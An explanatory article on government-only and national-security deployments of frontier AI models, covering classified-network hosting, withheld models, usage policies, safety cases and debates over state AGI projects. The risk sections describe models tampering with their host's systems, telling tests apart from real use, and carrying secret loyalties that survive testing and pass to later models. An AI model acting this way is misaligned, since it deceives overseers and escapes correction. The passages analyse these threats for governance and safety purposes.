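# Government and national-security-only deployments of frontier AI models

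## What government-only access to an AI model means

Government-only access to an AI model means that a developer supplies the model, or a version of it, to state bodies but not to the general public. Since 2024, leading American developers have made several arrangements described this way, chiefly with US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The practice matters for safety because the strongest models now have skills, above all in breaking into computer systems, that could do great harm if misused. People disagree about whether restricting such a model to a state makes catastrophe less likely, partly because the phrase "government-only access" covers arrangements that have little in common.

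### Models, rules and networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a threshold for model size or training compute, and adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model has in use. A model that can search a military database therefore raises different concerns from the same model in a chat window.

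A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Ordinary customers do not have the weights and instead send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company operates, so the developer can change the terms or end the service. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on isolated classified systems with "no usage policy to negotiate".

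A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. Like other contract terms, it is enforced only when someone notices a breach and acts on it. Models are also trained to refuse some requests, and they do so when asked, regardless of the contract. These refusals need not match the policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps test versions with no safeguards, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview labels "helpful only". A customer could in principle receive a model that refuses very little, even if the usage policy is strict.

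A classified network is a government computer network approved for secret information and closed to the public internet. Azure Government Secret is one commercial cloud of this kind. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, US citizens with security clearances run it, and it connects directly to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret material.

The Pentagon assigns such clouds an impact level based on how sensitive the data in them may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* assigns level 2 to information approved for public release and level 4 to controlled unclassified information. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The January 2025 cloud guide from the DoD (2025) lists no level above 6, but officials also refer to a level 7.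 DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the most stringent level, for top secret and other highly sensitive material.

A commercial model can work with secret data without being trained on it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a system in which an analyst types a question and software searches a library holding only the documents that analyst may see. The software passes the relevant extracts to the model, which writes an answer, and the system often deletes the exchange afterwards. The model's weights do not change, and it can be the same model the public uses.

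### Four arrangements under one phrase

A government version is a variant of a commercial model that the developer has trained or configured for state customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced a set of such models, which are available only to people who work in classified environments and "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

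A developer may instead host a public model on a classified network without changing the model. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way, through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic has since described Claude as part of "mission workflows" there.

A developer can instead withhold a model, so that the public cannot use it in any form but selected organizations, including state agencies, can. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency was using it.

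With state access before public release, the government gets the model early and others get it later. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which they could use certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, the organisations approved for early use, get them.

These examples are exclusive in different senses. Claude Gov is an exclusive product, but the public can buy other models in the same family, so outsiders miss little general capability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview's capability from the public, but gave the model to private organisations that maintain important software as well as to the state. Only the early-access window in the June order would limit a frontier capability to the state and the developer, for a month at most.

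Arguments about government-only access often confuse hosting or customising a public model for government use with withholding a model from the public. Hosting or customising a public model changes what a state can do but not what anyone else can do, so it cannot lower the risk of misuse by outsiders, however securely the agency runs the model. Withholding a model from the public can lower that risk.

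### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers have a formal way to decide whether a model is fit for release, called a safety case, which helps explain why withholding models became attractive. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have used the method for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives to meet, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

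A safety case's objective can be a number. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable when the annual probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% over a deployment period as an example threshold for catastrophe. Both figures are illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by about four orders of magnitude, so "safe enough" has no settled meaning yet. Buhl and colleagues also note the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works.

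The simplest kind of safety case rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would build one. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are easier to run than the real thing and which anyone using those methods would have to be able to perform. The developer trains the model to do the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails. The argument also assumes that this training brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers will be. The second assumption is hard to defend, since users may combine the model with software that no tester thought of.

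An inability argument has one great convenience. If it succeeds, it holds in any realistic setting, even with the weights published, and the developer need not care who the users are. A rough formula makes the point. Suppose that *N* people can use a model, that a fraction *m* of them want to cause a catastrophe, and that each of those succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of catastrophes from misuse is then

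*N* × *m* × *p*.

An inability argument shows that *p* is close to zero, so *N* hardly matters. Once a model passes the dangerous tests, *p* is no longer negligible, and the developer has to reduce the other terms or lower *p* by other means. Safeguards that block or divert dangerous requests lower *p*. Restricting access lowers *N* and, if the vetting works, *m*. Buhl and colleagues include who can use the model, and how, in a safety case's scope, so a developer can narrow that scope when it can no longer support an inability argument.

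Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would argue that a model is safe based first on its inability to do harm, then on control measures, then on evidence that it behaves well although it could do harm, and finally on the advice of other AI systems. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise expects both inability and control arguments to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025) still treated inability arguments about cyber misuse as the pressing near-term task. Fourteen months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, although the company's safety policy did not require it to.

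Withholding a model is therefore one of several possible responses to a failed test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Those developers lowered *p* and left *N* unchanged. The formula counts harm by malicious users but omits harm that the model does without being told to and harm by a government that the developer has approved.

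### Two hypotheses and five routes to catastrophe

Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk as extremely large-scale harm, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. This definition includes coups as well as pandemics.

One hypothesis is that restricting the most dangerous models to governments lowers the total risk, because governments are few, can vet users and guard secrets, and answer to laws that criminals ignore. A rival hypothesis is that the restriction puts dangerous capabilities under the control of fewer, less accountable people, and that this adds at least as much risk as it removes. People could agree on every mechanism and still hold either view, because the dispute is largely about how much weight to give each route to catastrophe.

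State-only access should reduce misuse by outsiders because fewer people, including the novices who worried testers in 2025, could use the model. The benefit lasts only until the developer or someone else offers an equal model to the public. Two months after Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a general release with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model. Restriction also makes defense harder. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a dilemma for governments, since defenders in allied countries need the same capabilities that justify restricting a model. A hospital that cannot use the best tool for finding flaws in its software stays exposed to attackers who find them by other means.

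Restricting a model to government use could raise or lower the risk that it is stolen or leaked. Closing public access stops outsiders from copying the model by training another on its answers, a technique called distillation. It does not protect the weights, which sit on the developer's servers whether or not the public can use the model. Each classified data centre that receives a copy is another place to steal the weights from, and a model that nobody else can have is a more valuable target. However, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. Restricting access therefore reduces the risk of theft if the state applies its security expertise to the developer's premises as well as its own. Otherwise, the risk stays about the same or grows with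 the number of copies.

**Loss of control** means a model pursuing ends that its operators did not intend, in ways that they cannot stop. Limiting the customers should leave this risk roughly unchanged, because the danger comes from inside whichever organisation uses the model. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a scenario of this kind, in which a model with powerful access tampers with its host organisation's systems or decisions and so makes later harm more likely. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should assess Mythos for this risk and not only for misuse.

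Fewer copies in use mean fewer occasions for something to go wrong, but a failure is worse in a defence ministry than in most places, and secrecy leaves fewer people who might notice it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before deployment can miss dangerous capabilities, and observation in use matters more. The closest study is *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), which covers models that companies use only internally. It does not analyse government projects, but it remarks in a note that many of the same concerns would remain if companies merged with such projects.

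Confining a model to government is likely to increase the risk of abuse by the state that holds it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains one mechanism, in which automated armies and bureaucracies are loyal to whoever commands them. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and software can replace them. A model that refuses fewer requests removes one obstacle to abuse, and a government that holds the weights also escapes the usage policy. If the public has nothing comparable, journalists, courts and opposition parties cannot easily find out what the model can do. As a partial remedy, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions in which classification may hide a record's content but never its existence.

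The size of this effect depends on the alternative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of AI systems that are secretly loyal to a single actor. They accept that government officials might plant such loyalties but see the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. If they are right, keeping a model from the state and leaving it with its developer still leaves a danger that someone will use it to seize power, and a state with working courts could check a company.

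**Escalation or racing between states.** Confinement probably worsens this risk too, though this is less certain. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* lists military escalation triggered by shifts in the international balance of power among the main dangers of advanced AI. A model reserved for one state's security services looks like a weapon to rival states, which cannot test it and have reason to assume the worst. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, which gives countries that are behind a motive to speed up or to act before that happens. Allies also have a reason, though a weaker one, to build their own model if another government can end their access. However, withholding a model also keeps it from rival states, and a rival that cannot study or copy the leading system may fall further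 behind. A wide gap could discourage a race or provoke a desperate one, depending on whether the government that is behind believes it can still catch up.

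## 2024: commercial models reach classified networks

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's and Meta's published rules forbade military use of their models. By the end of November, OpenAI had deleted its ban, Meta had made an exception for the United States and four allies, and Anthropic was supplying Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. The public could already use the same models or others in the same families.

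### From bans to exceptions

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the rewritten policy still forbade customers to harm others or to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI had not announced the deletion. Spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement printed by Verdict, OpenAI added that the word "military" in the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

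A narrow exemption for defensive cybersecurity would have covered the DARPA project, but OpenAI instead allowed any military task that did not count as causing harm or making weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that this left room to support "operational infrastructures". Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, saw a move from safety to legality as the standard, and much of what armies do is lawful. Felix replied that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop weapons or injure people. It is also unclear how much the old ban had achieved. In 2023 OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its service suggested that military staff were already using them for paperwork.

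Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. It had been preparing a version for intelligence agencies since 2022, before the policy changed. In May, Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the company had placed a GPT-4 model in a cloud with no internet connection, after 18 months of work that included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, which a Microsoft executive called the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The CIA already had a chatbot for unclassified work, but its analysts wanted one that could read secret material. A CIA official described getting generative AI onto intelligence data as a race between countries.

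Anthropic changed its terms only for selected government customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, let the company tailor restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judged the remaining safeguards adequate. The general policy forbade tracking a person's location or communications without consent, which would rule out much ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic said in the accompanying announcement that selected agencies could now use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting secret campaigns of influence or sabotage, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy. Agencies still could not use Claude for disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship or malicious cyber operations.

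The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's grade for models it judged not to need its stricter precautions. In effect, Anthropic relied on an inability argument, that these models were too weak to contribute much to a catastrophe. It offered two of them, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, through Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies.

Meta followed in November. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, the company's family of models with published weights. He listed Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults sooner, and Scale AI was training Llama further to help plan operations and identify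 adversaries' vulnerabilities. According to the Deccan Herald, Meta kept its general ban on military use and treated this as an exception. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reported similar access for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced the partnership that took Claude onto classified networks.

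### How a model gets onto a classified network

An analyst on a closed network cannot send a question to a developer's ordinary servers, so a copy of the model has to run inside the network. In the arrangement that Anthropic and Palantir announced, Anthropic supplied Claude, and Amazon supplied the cloud and SageMaker, its service for running models. Palantir supplied the software that analysts use and the environment everything ran in, which the Pentagon had approved for Impact Level 6.

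The partners described a hosted service and did not mention transferring the model's weights to an agency. The working copy of the weights is therefore most likely on the hosting companies' servers, with the agency receiving only the model's answers. Microsoft ran both the service and the cloud for its isolated GPT-4. CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) identifies that cloud as Azure Government Top Secret. In either case, the developer has to rely on another company's guards and staff to protect its most valuable asset.

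**Accreditation.** Officials approve both the hosting environment and the AI system that runs in it. The Defense Information Systems Agency accredits environments at each impact level, and Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies accredited at level 6. Microsoft's AI service went live on a secure cloud on 2 May 2024, but intelligence agencies could not rely on it until they had tested and accredited it, and Fortune (2024) reported three weeks later that they had not finished. A standing committee and the director of the National Security Agency issue most of the security rules for classified networks, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out their roles.

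A developer without accreditation can save time by deploying its model in an environment that is already accredited. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies familiar with public-sector contracting had an advantage, and FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* described other AI companies teaming up with approved cloud providers. A few hosting companies therefore had considerable influence over which models reached secret data.

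A developer can replace a public model overnight, but on an isolated network someone has to bring in the new version as a separate copy, and the host and the agency have to accept it. In October 2024, the White House told the Department of Energy to build the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models quickly and securely into its classified test facilities, so such transfers were probably not yet routine. The delay was still a concern in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Safety fixes are delayed too. If a developer discovers a trick that defeats the model's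 refusals, it can fix the public version at once, but the classified copy stays vulnerable to its own users until someone replaces it.

Microsoft's GPT-4 was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them, as is normal for a deployed model. The usual worry is that the provider will save customers' questions and documents and train a later model on them. An isolated network prevents this unless someone deliberately carries the data out.

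The air gap would not solve the problem if an agency trained a model on secret files itself. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that an assistant trained on all of an agency's files could reveal the names of agents in Asia to an analyst cleared only for Iraq. The October 2024 memorandum also warned that a model trained on classified data could leak it if someone later ran the model on a less secure network. Keeping the documents in a separate, searchable library avoids both problems.

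Anthropic's 2024 policy relied on the company's own "detections and monitoring" to find violations, after which it could suspend a customer. On a classified network, the developer cannot see the agency's questions or the model's answers, so it has to rely mostly on contract terms. Anthropic's terms for government buyers who go through a reseller require them to answer reasonable requests for information about their use, but an agency may be unable to describe a secret operation to a company whose staff lack clearance. A developer that did learn of a breach would need the host's help to switch off the model, because it cannot reach the network. The ban on designing weapons therefore depended on the agency's good faith and on what the model refused to do. This weakness mattered in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over who may limit military use.

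### Weights that anyone can download

Agencies could use Llama without this cooperation. IBM was bringing it to national security agencies' own data centres, where an agency holds the weights and can keep using them whatever Meta later decides. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, as Scale AI was doing. This training can remove refusals as well as add skills. Meta has no technical means to monitor that work, correct the model or stop its use.

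Meta's announcement therefore changed less than Anthropic's. Any agency could already have downloaded Llama and lacked only permission, which matters mainly to contractors and government lawyers who take a licence seriously. According to GZERO Media, Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military question-answering chatbot called ChatBIT on the older Llama 2, although Meta's policy forbade military use and espionage. They expected it to help with intelligence analysis and command decisions. Reuters reported on their paper on 1 November, three days before Meta opened Llama to the American military.

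A developer whose model is hosted on a classified network still has a weak check on the state, through its contracts and its supply of new versions. An agency worried that a supplier might cut it off therefore has good reason to prefer downloadable weights, even when a hosted model is more capable.

### The October 2024 memorandum and its framework

Developers were poorly placed to monitor what agencies did, so the government's own rules mattered more. On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the nearly 40-page document as by far the most comprehensive of its kind to that date. Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and manage its risks more carefully. A companion framework contained most of the detailed limits.

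The memorandum (White House, 2024) set up voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, was to test at least two models within 180 days for their ability to assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The National Security Agency would run classified cyber tests. The Department of Energy would test models for nuclear and radiological risks, both as supplied and after further training to bring out more ability, and would finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

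These tests assessed the danger a model posed regardless of who used it. The memorandum expressly gave the institute no role in judging whether a model was fit for the government's national security work, and left that decision to the agency that wanted to use it.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied whenever AI formed part of a national security system, meaning a government computer system used for intelligence, military or classified work. It prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to:

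- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised constitutional or other legal rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion;
- infer someone's emotional state from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
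- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequate warning to readers;
- remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

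Some of these prohibitions added little because they banned only what was already unlawful. The casualty rule allowed a use under certain conditions rather than banning it. The clauses on immigration and nuclear weapons were firmer because they reserved decisions for people, however well the software performed. The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive and did not forbid AI in targeting. Anthropic's contracts were therefore stricter on weapons than the government's rules, which made a conflict likely once the military wanted to do more with Claude.

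A second category, "high-impact" uses, included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Starting 180 days after the framework's release, an agency had to write down the purpose before such a use, explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and abandon the plan if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. An agency that could not inspect a commercial model's training data had to get an adequate description of the data from the supplier. Agencies also had to train operators in how the system fails and continue monitoring it after deployment.

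An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these steps for up to a year, and could renew the waiver, after finding that the step would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. The adviser also received a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The public was to get the number of waivers and any oversight reports that could be declassified. The framework gave nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court, so compliance depended on officials and on the president wanting it followed.

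President Trump withdrew both documents on 5 June 2026 through NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the Biden memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Trump gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. He also ordered a classified annex and an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

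The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead reads NSPM-11 and the June executive order on early access together as a more cautious, "custodial" stance. His description fits the government's new interest in controlling how it receives models and who may alter them, but it fits the limits on agencies less well. NSPM-11 bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, makes commanders accountable, and calls for standard testing methods. But its public text does not repeat the bans on automated immigration decisions or on removing people from nuclear decisions, and it does not require agencies to publish how often they waive their own rules.

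## 2024 and 2025: should states alone hold the most capable models?

While agencies were moving public models onto classified networks, researchers were debating who should control more capable systems that did not yet exist. These were artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Some writers concluded that only a government could keep such systems safe. Others thought that a government with sole control of them would be one of the main dangers.

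Much of this writing is about who should build the strongest models, whereas government-only access restricts who may use them. Who builds a model does not determine who can use it, since several companies could each build a model and sell it only to the state, or a single state-run project could sell its model to everyone. The points about theft and racing mostly concern building, while those about misuse and seizures of power apply to any model that only a state can use.

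### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for state control in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued that no other arrangement was sane.

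Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably work with the AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think it had to nationalise the laboratories. He suggested a joint venture between the AI developers, the large cloud companies and the government. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site with a trillion-dollar computing cluster. Congress and even the vice president had known nothing of the Manhattan Project, so he suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

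He argued in part that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a democracy should not leave control of it to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. In his view, courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies had failed their first test. He also doubted that any company could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence without government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres. He thought this reason might be enough by itself to make his case.

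Aschenbrenner also gave safety as a reason. Competing companies might race through the most dangerous months, but a project with a clear lead could delay a training run to investigate warning signs. He admitted that he was not confident a government would manage this competently.

Under his plan, the government would keep military uses for itself, but companies could sell civilian products once the world had stabilised, much as Boeing built bombers and later used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also expected developers to keep publishing the weights of models a couple of years behind the best. He did not explain who would decide that the world had stabilised, and a government with a monopoly would have reasons to say it had not.

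*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) repeats the security argument and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated the leading American laboratories. It also warns that a national project would concentrate power and would need checks like those on nuclear weapons.

Critics disputed both the forecast and the framing. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* grants that governments would fight to lock everyone else out if AGI were a single oracle and army that could carry out any command. But AGI might be a general input to thousands of products, and then a state could protect its military applications without controlling the whole industry. The deployments of 2024 fit this second picture, since agencies kept their data and tools secret while using models that anyone could buy. The second picture fits less well when the model itself has the dangerous skill, such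 as breaking into computers.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI primarily as a national security issue is itself dangerous. It draws on research by Sears (2023) into why great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity's survival, and criticises Aschenbrenner for neglecting the option of pausing development and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

### Deterrence without a monopoly

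*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) agreed that superintelligence is a matter of national security but rejected a government monopoly. It was partly a response to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, the contractor that was adapting Llama for the military.

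They thought such a project would provoke China to attack it. Satellites would easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips, and China would not wait for the Americans to finish. It would be at its rival's mercy if the project succeeded, and it would suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their AI.

The authors expect these fears to produce a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that suspected a rival of racing for dominance would first spy on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to sabotage the model's training, attack the data centre's cooling and power systems more openly, and eventually bomb the building. If every state knows that its rivals can do this, none should attempt a monopoly.

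To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states make their likely responses clear, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a threatening project from one that merely serves consumers. Government-only models make this distinction harder because rivals cannot try them out. The theory also depends on rivals detecting a dangerous project in time and roughly agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

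Hendrycks and his co-authors would also restrict access, but their concern is terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and would agree to prohibit the release of weights for any model with expert-level virology skills. Companies would check their customers' identities. New anonymous accounts would face the full safeguards, while a virologist with a legitimate need could use the dangerous capabilities after verification. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified, but they would not license developers. A private scientist could therefore qualify for access that Aschenbrenner's project might deny during its dangerous early years.

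The two proposals differ most sharply over theft. Aschenbrenner wanted the government involved because he thought only it could protect the weights from China. Hendrycks and colleagues think protection against a superpower is implausible. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that forcing them out would send their talent abroad. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release the weights on principle. They think publishing the weights may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can recall published weights and terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. If they are right, confining a model to one government could still keep it from criminals, but it would give that government little lasting advantage over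 its main rival.

### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner assumed that merging the Western laboratories would make the arrival of superintelligence safer. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined that assumption in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the overall effect of a merger very unclear, but guessed that it would probably be bad.

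A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. But regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition has some safety benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to pause before building anything much smarter than people. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A larger bureaucracy could also slow the Americans down. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to pause at that point.

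Centralising could also either strengthen or weaken security. One project has fewer systems to defend and can use the government's best protection, but it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate projects would have, which would give spies more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson thought that centralising was more likely to stop less capable thieves than China. They also saw no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects.

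Their main worry was that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, it would collect more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would fall further behind. Because a president can supervise one project more closely than five, the project and the government would become closely tied and less likely to check each other.

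A government could write safeguards into the project's design, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models and forbidding the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But while companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive, a powerful project could ignore such rules or have them changed. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed strong enough to prevent this.

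They also said they could be wrong if only a single project can be secured, if regulation fails to slow competing companies, or if China cannot speed up. Their conclusion depends partly on how they weigh the risks. They put the chance of disaster from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks that disaster is much more likely could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race.

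Forethought also described designs between the two extremes. A central project might only train and test the basic models, then share slightly weaker versions with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue, but a central body would have to approve the training of any much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

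Several governments could also share control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published as unfinished work, examined whether governments should build AGI together. In a Forethought interview about the series, Hadshar discussed a model based on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites from 1964. It would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Sharing control would make it harder for one country's leader to use AGI for private ends, if the other members could block the system's use and not just vote on its budget.

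### How AI could replace accomplices

Aschenbrenner trusted a government chain of command partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. Yet he observed in a footnote that a company head who planned a coup might not need any employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president might not need human help either if AI had replaced most soldiers and officials. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) warned of this possibility in detail.

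The first danger is that AI replaces the soldiers, police officers and officials who might otherwise refuse to join a coup. A head of state with an army of machines that follows every order from the top could stage a coup without secretly tampering with the systems.

Models could also have secret loyalties. For example, a developer's chief executive could train a model to behave normally in tests while serving the executive's interests. If the military then used the model to control weapons, it could turn them against the government. As AI systems take over building their successors, a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models without further human involvement.

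Exclusive access is a third danger. A small group might be the only people able to use a model with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. They could use many copies of it to build up their power until a coup was possible.

Government-only access to a leading model creates this last condition directly. It would also help a government replace soldiers with machines, though it does not do so by itself. It could increase or reduce the risk of secret loyalties, because security agencies might examine a model more thoroughly than a company would, but fewer outside experts could check the agencies' work. All three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the chatbots that agencies were using in 2024. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the report's case rests on reasoning about future systems.

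The authors recommend safeguards for both developers and governments:

- Developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' intended behaviour and their government contracts, and test whether the models comply.
- Independent auditors should examine models for secret loyalties, and strong internal security should prevent staff from inserting them.
- Developers should disclose what their models can do and share the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies.
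- Governments should build up technical expertise for overseeing the developers and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.
- No single person should command enough military AI to carry out a coup.
- Governments should avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary.

A legislature, the courts and an outside auditor could use the same model as the defence ministry without a public release that would also make it available to criminals. This would keep the number of users low while allowing independent bodies to recognise abuse. It would work only if those bodies had staff who understood the model and were free to report what they found.

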